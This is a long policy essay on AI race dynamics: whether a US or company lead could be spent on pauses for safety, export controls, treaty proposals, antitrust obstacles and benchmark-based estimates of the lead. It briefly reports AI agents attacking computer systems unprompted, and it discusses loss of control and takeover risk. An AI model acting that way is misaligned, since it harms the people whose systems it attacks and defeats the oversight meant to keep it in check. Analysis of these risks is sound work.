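Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national lead in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays on AI and national security. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he expects AI systems to take over AI research and quickly produce superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any person. He thinks the United States may have to slow down partway through, perhaps for six months, to make sure its systems are safe, or that it could keep going but move a large share of its computing power from capability research to safety.

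Aschenbrenner argues that with a two-month lead the United States could not delay for safety work, because fear of China would push it to go at full speed. With a two-year lead, it could "cash in" part of that time, and a six-month delay would still leave it 18 months ahead. He gives two years as an example of a healthy lead and does not derive it from an estimate of how long the safety work would take.

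He also thinks a lead in superintelligence could decide a war. In 1991 an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced than Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground campaign. If AI compressed decades of military research into a few years, a lead of one to three years might give the same advantage. Like Bostrom, he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough if AI improves very fast.

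This is why he considers a treaty unstable. The arms control agreements of the 1980s left each side with thousands of nuclear warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could gain that lead by cheating with a secret crash programme.

The same reasoning makes a lead harder to use. A government that believed a lead of a few months could decide a war would want a large reserve, perhaps a year, before it let its developers slow down. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (Dan Wang, 2026) puts the American lead at six to nine months, which would leave such a government with no margin. Aschenbrenner's plan therefore requires the United States to lengthen its lead before using any of it to slow down.

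### Export controls as a way to buy time

The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its adversary back. Speeding up leaves less time to be careful. Export controls widen the lead without that drawback, and the country can use the extra time for safety. In Amodei's example, a country two years ahead spends six months making sure what it builds is safe, the same proportion as in Aschenbrenner's example. Amodei described this as his best guess and conceded that it "may be futile".

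Amodei has kept to this argument since. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* discussed the risks of powerful AI. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, the essay urged democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, using chip controls among other means. In his later essay on AI policy, Amodei credited the controls with a major part in the American lead and proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. That September, he wrote that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He believed coordinated pacing could provide that time without the United States losing its lead.

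Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argued that with tighter controls and less copying, the United States might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It estimated the lead at the time as "at least several months", so most of the target lead did not yet exist. Its main reason for optimism was a forecast that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

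Nvidia objects that the export controls create customers for Huawei and so help China build its own chip industry. Amodei thought this was probably right over 10 to 15 years, but he expected the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. If he is right about the date, a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2038 is a small drawback. If dangerous AI doesn't arrive until then, the controls may have used up the American advantage too early.

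### Plan B, or burning the lead

Under Greenblatt's Plan B, a willing US government secures one to three years for safety without a strong international agreement. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh's guest post for the AI Futures Project, describes how this might work. The government would build a lead of at least a year, have its developers make the most capable AI they could still control, and then use the lead to have that AI do alignment research. It would coordinate willing projects and sabotage the others, including Chinese ones.

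Sabotage helps explain how a plan could offer three years when the US lead is less than one. By slowing its own development, the United States can only use the lead it already has. To gain more time, it has to slow China down, by methods ranging from refusing to sell chips to attacking data centres. Marsh warns that sabotage would still gain much less time than a deal and could plausibly lead to a world war.

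Marsh also doubts that Plan B would end well. The United States might use its AI to impose its will on China, or hand control to systems it did not fully trust. China might anticipate either and escalate. The two countries could still make a deal, but after years of hostile chip-building it would be harder to verify. Marsh thinks an early agreement would at least halve the risk of catastrophe compared with Plan B.

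### Forethought's calculation

Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought in October 2026, claimed that the United States could draw on its computing power to rebuild a lead it had used up. He estimated that it has about nine times as much computing power as China. He envisions a slowdown in which companies limit the computing power they use for research but keep selling their models.

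Several American companies share the country's computing power, so a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack therefore estimates that the American laboratory would do research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable AI.

The simple rule that research speed rises with the square root of computing power gives nearly the same answer, since √3.5 is about 1.9. The table applies this rule to an American laboratory that limits its capability research while the Chinese one uses all its computing power. It gives the lead in months of the Chinese laboratory's work and assumes no copying.

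| Share of American computing power used for capability research | Speed compared with the Chinese laboratory | Change in the lead each month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1 month |
| 29 percent | 1.0 | None |
| 57 percent | 1.4 | +0.4 months |
| 100 percent | 1.9 | +0.9 months |

If American laboratories stopped capability research for three months, they would lose three months of their lead and need about three and a half months at full speed to regain it. They could instead use 29 percent of their computing power for capability research indefinitely, keep their lead, and put the other 71 percent into safety, security and customers. Parrack suggests using twice as much computing power for research as China does, as in the third row, so that the lead keeps growing during the slowdown.

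These results look too good given the actual lead. A laboratory that had been 1.9 times as fast for one year would have gained almost eleven months, more than the lead Wang reports. Perhaps the advantage is recent. Parrack expects computing power to matter more as AI systems do more of the research. Chinese companies have probably also made up much of the difference by copying. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how knowledge can reach laboratories with less computing power when researchers gossip, change jobs or work out a method from public information. Just learning that something is possible can prompt others to work on it.

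If copying supplied 47 percent of the Chinese laboratory's progress (a *k* of 0.47), the laboratory would keep pace with an American one running at full speed. The United States would then lose less of its lead during a pause than the table shows, but it could not count on regaining the lost time afterwards unless it also stopped the copying.

### If China pools its chips or gets more of them

Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs apart. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) observed that China can already give a few priority projects enough computing power to compete, despite having much less in total. AI Futures' *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which a single Chinese project has 10 percent of the world's computing power, against 15 to 20 percent for the leading American company. By the square-root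 rule, the American company would be only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast, and would need seven to thirteen months to recover from a three-month pause.

Parrack's figures are more favourable to the United States. He calculates that if China put half of all its computing power into research, each leading American laboratory could match that amount with a small fraction of its own computing power. On both estimates the American leader would stay ahead, but on the less favourable one it could not pause often.

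He also asks what would happen if export controls failed during a slowdown. If the Chinese laboratory doubled its computing power, the American advantage in computing power would fall from 3.5 times to 1.75 times, and the advantage in speed from 1.9 times to 1.3 times. Recovering from the three-month pause would then take more than nine months.

Some chips certainly reach China despite export controls. Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had just alarmed American investors, probably had about 50,000 chips, some of them smuggled. He argued that the controls could never have stopped purchases of that size but could keep a company from getting a million chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more pessimistic and predicts that controls alone will mostly fail to gain the United States more time.

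The American government can also choose to allow chip sales to China. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* describes a reported American plan to sell China chips about 18 months behind the best. Nvidia's H200 is well behind the American frontier but still has about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's 910C. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* defends tight restrictions but acknowledges that Chinese companies have built competitive models with a fraction of the computing power. For a safety plan, a change of policy may be a bigger worry than smuggling, because one administration could allow the sale of chips that another was withholding to keep a lead large enough for a pause.

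The remaining objection Parrack considers is that the United States might slow down too much and lose its lead by accident. He thinks the risk is worth taking, partly because moving fast can also cause delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of this. He also expects the United States' larger supply of computing power to protect it if the two countries end up level. That supply would offer less protection if China moved ahead, because the 1.9 figure assumes equally capable AI, and better Chinese systems would get more research out of each chip.

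### Theft during a slowdown

Aschenbrenner thought better algorithms might soon be worth as much to American companies as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, and that a spy could pass on the essential ideas in a one-hour call. Theft of a model's weights would be worse, because if the model could do AI research, China could use it to start its own rapid takeoff and might overtake the United States by taking less care.

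A pause just before the most dangerous stage would therefore halt American companies' progress while they hold the models most worth stealing. They need good security before they can safely pause, but Parrack thinks they are not on course to withstand attacks by a foreign government and will probably need help from the US government. A mild slowdown that begins earlier is better than waiting for one long pause, because it gives companies time to improve security while their models are less worth stealing.

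### Whether a lead makes agreement with China harder

China's government objects to the policy in principle. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI and using technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. The controls do seem to affect Chinese companies. Anthropic's *2028* quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who said that access to the restricted chips would make a "huge, really huge" difference. Anthropic says that claims that the controls are futile come mainly from officials and state media. It wants tighter controls, so its choice of Chinese sources is hardly neutral, but the executive had no obvious reason to exaggerate the company's weakness.

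Controls that hurt this much may provoke a response. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. In an earlier footnote, Aschenbrenner expected a strong incentive to disable a rival's computing clusters before its lead became permanent. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that by treating AI as a contest for national survival, he makes the dangerous race he describes more likely. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a critical commentary on Amodei's essay, supports the controls but considers an aggressively adversarial framing harmful.

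Supporters of a national lead, including Anthropic, believe it would help in talks with China. Once the United States was clearly going to win, Aschenbrenner would offer a deal in which China accepted limits on dangerous AI in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. Amodei doubted in 2025 that talks could achieve much without overwhelming evidence of danger, though he thought even an agreement that made AI 10 percent safer would be worth having.

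Marsh points out that a longer American lead gives China more reason to make a deal, because it expects to lose the race, but gives the United States less reason, because it expects to win. A longer lead may help bring about a deal if China is the reluctant party, but it may hinder one if the United States is reluctant or if both are already willing.

Marsh's case for seeking an agreement now is stronger than Aschenbrenner's case for waiting. Each year of delay adds to the number of chips that inspectors would have to find, and more of China's will come from its own factories, for which the United States has no sales records. Marsh would start with a narrow agreement in which each country lets the other verify what its large data centres are doing. Neither country would have to slow down or give up any lead.

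## The case that no lead is enough and slowing must be agreed

Plans that use a lead for safety work give a company or country between one month and three years to do it. Some researchers think the work could take a decade or more. Nobody is that far ahead, so in their view rivals will have to slow down together. Others, including Amodei and many employees of AI companies, accept that development will continue but want companies and governments to set its speed jointly.

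### Plan A: a decade of slower development

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, does not expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead, or to slow down alone. Its *AI 2040* recommends an international deal, called Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China make the deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen, one of the scenario's writers, as wanting development to take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of one year.

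AI would keep improving during that decade. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they hold it at about the level of the most brilliant people and put huge numbers of AIs at that level to work on alignment inside closely guarded data centres. Companies have to publish their AI research, and dozens catch up with the frontier, so nobody has much of a lead to protect.

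The two countries do not need to trust each other, because they take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and inspectors could trace the others through sales records. It calculates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. By the square-root rule, such a project would work at about 12 percent of full speed (√0.015 ≈ 0.12), so a year's progress would take it about eight years. However, it could use everything that other developers were required to publish, which might shorten that time considerably.

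The writers have reasons not to go even slower. Arms control agreements tend to break down, and Astral Codex Ten points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so people may eventually be able to train dangerous systems on hardware too small for inspectors to find.

### Plan S: a halt that could last decades

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the draft treaty that the AI Futures Project calls Plan S. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, developers in another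 country would probably catch up within a couple of years, so the treaty has to cover the whole world.

It would limit the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | Allowed |

Nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, though people could keep using R1 itself. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

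These limits would not work for long on their own, because better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need approval. The treaty would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues dislike this but see no alternative. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for inspectors to interview.

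They allow for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They also doubt that AI systems can do the safety research quickly, since early systems may not be good enough at it and more capable ones may be misaligned. Plan C depends on this help, because its few months can produce years' worth of research only if the company can trust the AI systems' results.

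Plan A takes a middle position on this point. It uses very capable AI for alignment research before the deal can collapse, whereas Plan S would prevent anyone from building such AI. The AI Futures Project regards Plan S as a serious alternative, and in an online discussion of *AI 2040*, someone replying for the writers conceded that it "might even be better than Plan A".

### Why a race for a lead may defeat itself

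Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues against the race using its supporters' own assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival that expects to lose has a strong reason to attack before the leader finishes. Hurrying also makes the winner more likely to lose control of its systems, and even a winner that keeps control may hold enough power to threaten democracy at home.

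Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it is confident that the other will too. Suppose each country values joint restraint at 4, winning a race at 3, an even race at 2, and holding back while its rival races at 1. If the chance that its rival holds back is *p*, restraint is worth 1 + 3*p* and racing is worth 2 + *p*. Restraint is better when *p* is above one half, so inspections that raise *p* can end the race. But if winning is worth 5, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, because racing is worth 2 + 3*p* and restraint is still worth 1 + 3*p*.

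The argument therefore depends on how good winning would be. Aschenbrenner thinks an American victory would be far better than a tie, so the argument will not persuade him, although he also worries that a rival might strike before a lead became permanent.

### Pacing the frontier together

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement whose 1,386 signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of AI development across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

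They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. That probably helped them gather so many signatures, because both people who want a long halt and people who want only an emergency brake could sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, thought the effort would work only if it was international, and warned that doing it badly could make things worse.

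A leading developer had already said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if the other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner", according to Lawfare, which was apparently quoting Anthropic's June 2026 report on recursive self-improvement. This fits Anthropic's February argument that one company's pause may do more harm than good. But if every developer sets the same condition and none can check whether the others have slowed down, none of them will.

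In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed three steps towards solving this problem:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every company takes in the independent evaluators that Anthropic has already committed to having. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work in a similar way.
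2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and they can verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in order and that some may be much harder than others.

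He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when studying the available models to learn about dangerous ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought there was plenty to learn from current models. He had also become convinced that developers needed more time to learn it, because AI was speeding up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

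The companies have not settled what a paced developer would limit. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, list three possibilities: models' capabilities, computing power, and the division of resources between current products and new systems. Lifland and colleagues would start with a temporary pause, during which companies could use their computing power only to serve customers. After that, companies might have to devote 70 percent of it to customers and 25 percent to safety work that they publish, leaving 5 percent for everything else.

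Eventually they would prefer to limit risk directly, and give less than 1 percent existential risk per month as an example. Such a limit could still allow a lot of danger, since 1 percent a month comes to about 11 percent over a year and 45 percent over five years.

### Where the two views part

| Question | AI Futures Project | Plan S | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should developers do now? | Pause AI research and development as soon as possible | Halt before AI can automate AI research | Continue, but more slowly |
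| How much time does safety need? | Many years | Potentially decades | Even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk |
| Are domestic measures enough? | Probably not | No | Apparently, if the country makes the right choices |
| When should countries reach an agreement? | During the pause | Before the halt, in stages if necessary | Last of the three steps, though not strictly |

Lifland infers Amodei's answer on domestic measures from how little Amodei wrote about international coordination in November. Amodei suggested then that the right choices could make the risks very small. Lifland does not believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up the work.

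The disagreement about domestic measures follows from the one about time. With a lead of *L* months, the United States can delay its own progress by *d* months without falling behind if *k*, the share of China's progress that comes from copying, is large enough:

*k* ≥ 1 − *L*/*d*

If the lead is eight months, a one-year delay requires *k* to be at least 33 percent, a two-year delay 67 percent, and a ten-year delay 93 percent. Domestic measures might therefore provide the first of Amodei's extra years. They could provide the second only if China relied heavily on copying or the United States found other ways to slow it. They could hardly provide the decade that Plan A calls for.

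Both Amodei and the AI Futures Project would now start with domestic measures. *AI 2040* puts the international deal before serious domestic regulation, but Lifland and colleagues wrote a month later that the reverse order might be better, because the US government could order a pause with almost no preparation. They see domestic measures mainly as a way to buy time for talks and show China that the United States is serious. Amodei expects such measures to make development much safer even if the talks fail.

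### Competition law

If American developers agreed among themselves to slow down, they might be running an illegal cartel, because they would be competitors jointly limiting what they produce. Courts treat some such agreements as illegal per se, without considering possible benefits, and judge others under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could promise to use the rule of reason for good-faith safety research. That promise might not protect a joint pause, even one meant to improve safety. In 1978 an association of engineers argued that it should be allowed to restrict competitive bidding because such bidding endangered public safety, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument.

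The first lawsuit came six days after Amodei's September essay. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers claimed the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, making paid subscriptions less valuable. They cited the public replies to Amodei's essay and the employees' statement as evidence. They did not object to any company slowing down on its own.

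*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that the complaint also cited Amodei's remark that coordination would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. Publicly supporting an essay is weak evidence of a deal, but the lawsuit gives companies a reason to minimize even informal talks.

The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the companies' sincerity, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse". These suspicions are reasonable, because an exemption broad enough to cover a slowdown might also help the leading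 companies protect their position. A law requiring every developer to slow down would avoid this problem, since each company would only have to obey it, but Leicht thinks Congress is unlikely to act in time.

### Whether an agreement could come in time

People who prefer to rely on a lead doubt that the United States could verify an agreement with China. Singer agrees that the science of verification is at an early stage, and the monitoring equipment for Plan A would take one to two years to prepare. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for slower development as "fearmongering", though Singer thinks this position may change if Chinese companies find serious dangers in their own models.

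Before Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, Campbell wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal* (2026) that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that cooperation on the worst risks was possible. After the meeting, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios. The two leaders met again in November, and Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

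Scher and colleagues answer, as Marsh did, that waiting makes verification harder, and add that governments may build secret facilities in the meantime. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which may already have enough political support. This addresses the worry about verification better than the worry about time, because superintelligence might arrive before the later stages.

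The other objection is that China will negotiate only if it expects to lose. Plan A partly concedes this, since one of its reasons for expecting China to sign is that China is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. A long American pause before the deal would weaken that reason. Suppose the United States pauses with an eight-month lead, and negotiating the deal and setting up monitoring equipment take 18 months. China will overtake the United States in that time unless copying American work supplies at least 56 percent of China's progress. If the talks then failed, the United States would have to fall back on Plan B without its lead.

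Lifland would resume development if China seemed determined to race regardless, so the United States need not pause for the full 18 months. A pause of two or three months would leave most of an eight-month lead. The AI Futures Project's order of events therefore makes sense if China shows within a few months whether it is willing to slow down, but is very risky if the talks continue without a clear answer.

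## How far apart AI developers have been

A two-month pause is fairly safe for a developer with an eight-month lead but reckless for one with a two-month lead. Nobody can observe a lead directly, because the time a follower needs to catch up becomes clear only once it has done so. Until then, people estimate the lead by comparing models' test scores and converting the difference into months. The estimate depends heavily on how they convert it and on which models they can test.

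### Turning scores into months

Many recent estimates use Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for each model. It borrows a method from exam marking, called item response theory, that can rank candidates who sat different papers. The method estimates how capable each model is and how hard each test is at the same time. In its usual form, a model of capability *C* succeeds at a task of difficulty *D* with probability

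*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* reflects how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. When *C* equals *D*, the model has an even chance. If a task is far too easy for two models, both will nearly always succeed, and their results will show little about which is better. So the index can measure gaps between the best models only if people keep writing harder tests.

The most direct way to convert a gap in scores into months is to look up when the leader first reached the follower's present score. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported such a comparison from October 2026, using a cybersecurity version of the ECI. The best open-weight model (one that anyone can download), GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. OpenAI's closed models had scored 157 in March and 162 in April, so GLM-5.3 was roughly six or seven months behind the closed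 frontier.

Matching dates shows how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level of capability, and it requires no assumption about how fast AI is improving. A lead, however, is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if the follower makes that progress as quickly as the leader did.

Another method divides the difference in scores by the frontier's usual rate of progress:

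gap in months = 12 × difference in points ÷ points gained per year

The best closed models scored 171 on the cybersecurity index in October, 11 points more than GLM-5.3. At 14 points a year, the recent trend on the general index, that gap represents more than nine months of progress. Comparing the dates when closed models and GLM-5.3 reached the same score gives a lag of six or seven months, because closed models had gained those 11 points at about 20 a year. Neither estimate is very precise, since some of the scores come from only a few tests.

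METR compares models by the length of the tasks they can do. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, then work out the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. If *T* is the doubling time,

gap = *T* × log₂(leader's task length ÷ follower's task length)

Suppose the leader's AI can do tasks that take a person 16 hours and the follower's can do tasks that take 8. The follower is seven months behind if the length of tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, or four months behind if progress has sped up and the length now doubles every four.

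Task length is easier to interpret than an index score because it suggests how much of a researcher's work a model could take over. But the estimates can be very uncertain. If the leader's true figure could be between 8 and 32 hours, the seven-month gap could be between zero and 14 months. Longer tasks are also expensive to write and to time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they grew.

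### Four months or eight days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it scored 174 on the ECI. The previous high was 169, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Dividing by the trend gives a lead of

12 × (174 − 169) ÷ 14 ≈ 4.3 months

On 17 November, however, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra alongside Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, with roughly the same score. Going by the dates, OpenAI was at most eight days behind.

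Four months is how long the frontier would have taken to gain five points at its usual pace. This measures the size of Anthropic's step, and would equal its lead only if OpenAI had started from 169 on the day Fable 5.2 came out. The eight days separate two public events. The public scores would be the same whether OpenAI finished its model well before 9 November or just after.

The trend itself may be out of date. In September Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had shared the old record of 169, so the company gained five points in roughly two months, a rate of 30 a year. One jump does not establish a new trend, but the choice of trend makes a big difference to the result:

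| Frontier's rate of progress | Length of a five-point lead |
|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 4.3 months |
| 20 points a year | 3 months |
| 30 points a year | 2 months |

Scores also change after a model's release. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. By 23 October the scores were 169 and 166, probably because Epoch AI had added results or adjusted the scale. A three-point revision equals two and a half months of progress at the older trend, so a calculated lead of one or two months is hard to take seriously.

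Results from other tests differ on who was ahead in November. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 65 to 62 on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put Astra first on a set of 206 professional tasks. When Hong's team had models do tasks from Epoch AI's own work, Astra averaged 65 percent against Epoch's employee standard, 17 points below Fable 5.2. It is reasonable to call the two models tied in general ability, but one could still be much more useful than the other for a particular job.

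### The gaps since 2023

OpenAI had the last long lead among American developers, at least among public models. It released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic took until March 2024 to release Claude 3 Opus, which was about as good or slightly better.

The table combines several kinds of evidence. Gaps in ECI points use the 14-point trend. The February 2025 comparison uses scores from Anthropic's own version of the index, which appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The nine-month figure comes from Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

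| Date | Who was behind whom | Gap | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Anthropic behind OpenAI | About 12 months | Releases of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek (Chinese, open weights) behind OpenAI (American, closed) | About 4 months | Releases of the o1 preview, in September 2024, and R1 |
| February 2025 | Anthropic behind OpenAI | More than 2 months | Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2 points less than o1, fully released in December 2024 |
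| Late 2025 | Chinese developers behind American ones | About 6 months | Estimate by Scher and colleagues |
| Autumn 2026 | Anthropic behind OpenAI | 1.7 months | 2 ECI points, from Lee |
| October 2026 | Google behind Anthropic and OpenAI | 2.6 months | 3 ECI points, from Mantell and Stewart |
| October 2026 | Open models behind closed ones, in cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Matching dates, from Mantell and Stewart |
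| 9 November 2026 | OpenAI behind Anthropic | 4.3 months | 5 ECI points |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic level | Roughly none | Nearly equal ECI scores |
| November 2026 | Chinese developers behind American ones | Possibly up to 9 months | Press report by Ahmed |
| November 2026 | American developers behind one another | Rarely more than a few months | Amodei's statement |
| November 2026 | Chinese developers behind American ones | Rarely more than 6–12 months | Amodei's statement |

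The gap between the leading American developers has clearly narrowed since 2023. Most of the narrowing seems to have happened by early 2025, a year before Anthropic gave up its unilateral promise to pause. Since then the lead has changed hands, and a developer that was behind one month has often caught up the next.

A single release can greatly change how far behind a developer appears to be. Gemini 3.8 Flash, released in early September 2026, scored 157, which put Google 12 points, or about ten months, behind the October leaders. Gemini 4 Argon, released on 13 October, cut the gap to 3 points. That 9-point change equals more than seven months of progress, which Google is unlikely to have made in six weeks. Flash models are its smaller and cheaper line, and it must have been working on Argon for some time.

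China's position is less clear. In July 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported major Chinese advances. In September, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that Chinese companies were still catching up despite having less computing power. Federal agencies had accused six of them of training on American models, though analysts thought this only partly explained the companies' progress. By the end of November, Ahmed described China's industry as under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation, and at risk of falling further behind.

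祁 describes the same reversal. The gap at one point shrank to a few months in 2025, when DeepSeek alarmed the American industry. By December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held nearly all of the top ten places on Artificial Analysis's index. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Fable 5.2. 祁 wonders whether this only reflects the timing of model releases or whether AI's growing role in AI research has started to favour the leaders. It is too early to say, because the change is only a few months old.

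Amodei's estimate, in the passage StanislavKrym reproduced, is consistent with most of these figures. He said that gaps are "rarely more than" a certain length, which is a rough upper limit, so the usual gap could be much smaller. He knows what Anthropic has built internally but presumably not what every rival has. He also had a reason to stress how close the race was, since he was explaining why a six-week delay was a large concession. Still, nothing in the record since early 2025 contradicts him.

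### Tuned models and uneven ones

A developer can train a model on material that closely resembles a well-known test, though this is harder if the test is private. This training raises the model's score more than its general ability, so the developer looks closer to the frontier than it is.

Artificial Analysis changed its tests in late October 2026, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning problems and more questions that it keeps private. Kimi K3.1 Pro had ranked fourth in the world on the old version. It fell to twelfth, partly because Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models in November. But 祁 thinks the new tests also exposed a real weakness that the old ones had missed, because the new tests put more weight on long, complex work that a model has to do by itself.

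If that is right, earlier reports of a narrowing gap may have been partly wrong. Mantell and Stewart reported in October that Hong and Greg Burnham had found something similar in an earlier test of models on Epoch AI's own work. The best closed models did well on clearly specified tasks such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those. An index of mostly short tests could show a gap of a few months between the two kinds of model when the gap in useful work is much bigger.

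Different developers also lead in different fields. According to Lee, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. If scores rise by 14 points a year, OpenAI was 1.7 months ahead overall and 2.6 months behind in software engineering. Kan and colleagues found the same weakness in the next version of Astra, which came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

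Ability in software engineering and AI research determines how fast a company can do safety research during a pause and how fast a rival can catch up. For a company thinking of slowing down, a lead in these areas therefore matters more than a lead in mathematics or law. A company's position on a general index may overstate or understate how much time it has to spare, and even the leader may have none. Tests of AI research abilities would be a better guide, but METR finds these abilities increasingly hard to measure.

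### What companies keep to themselves

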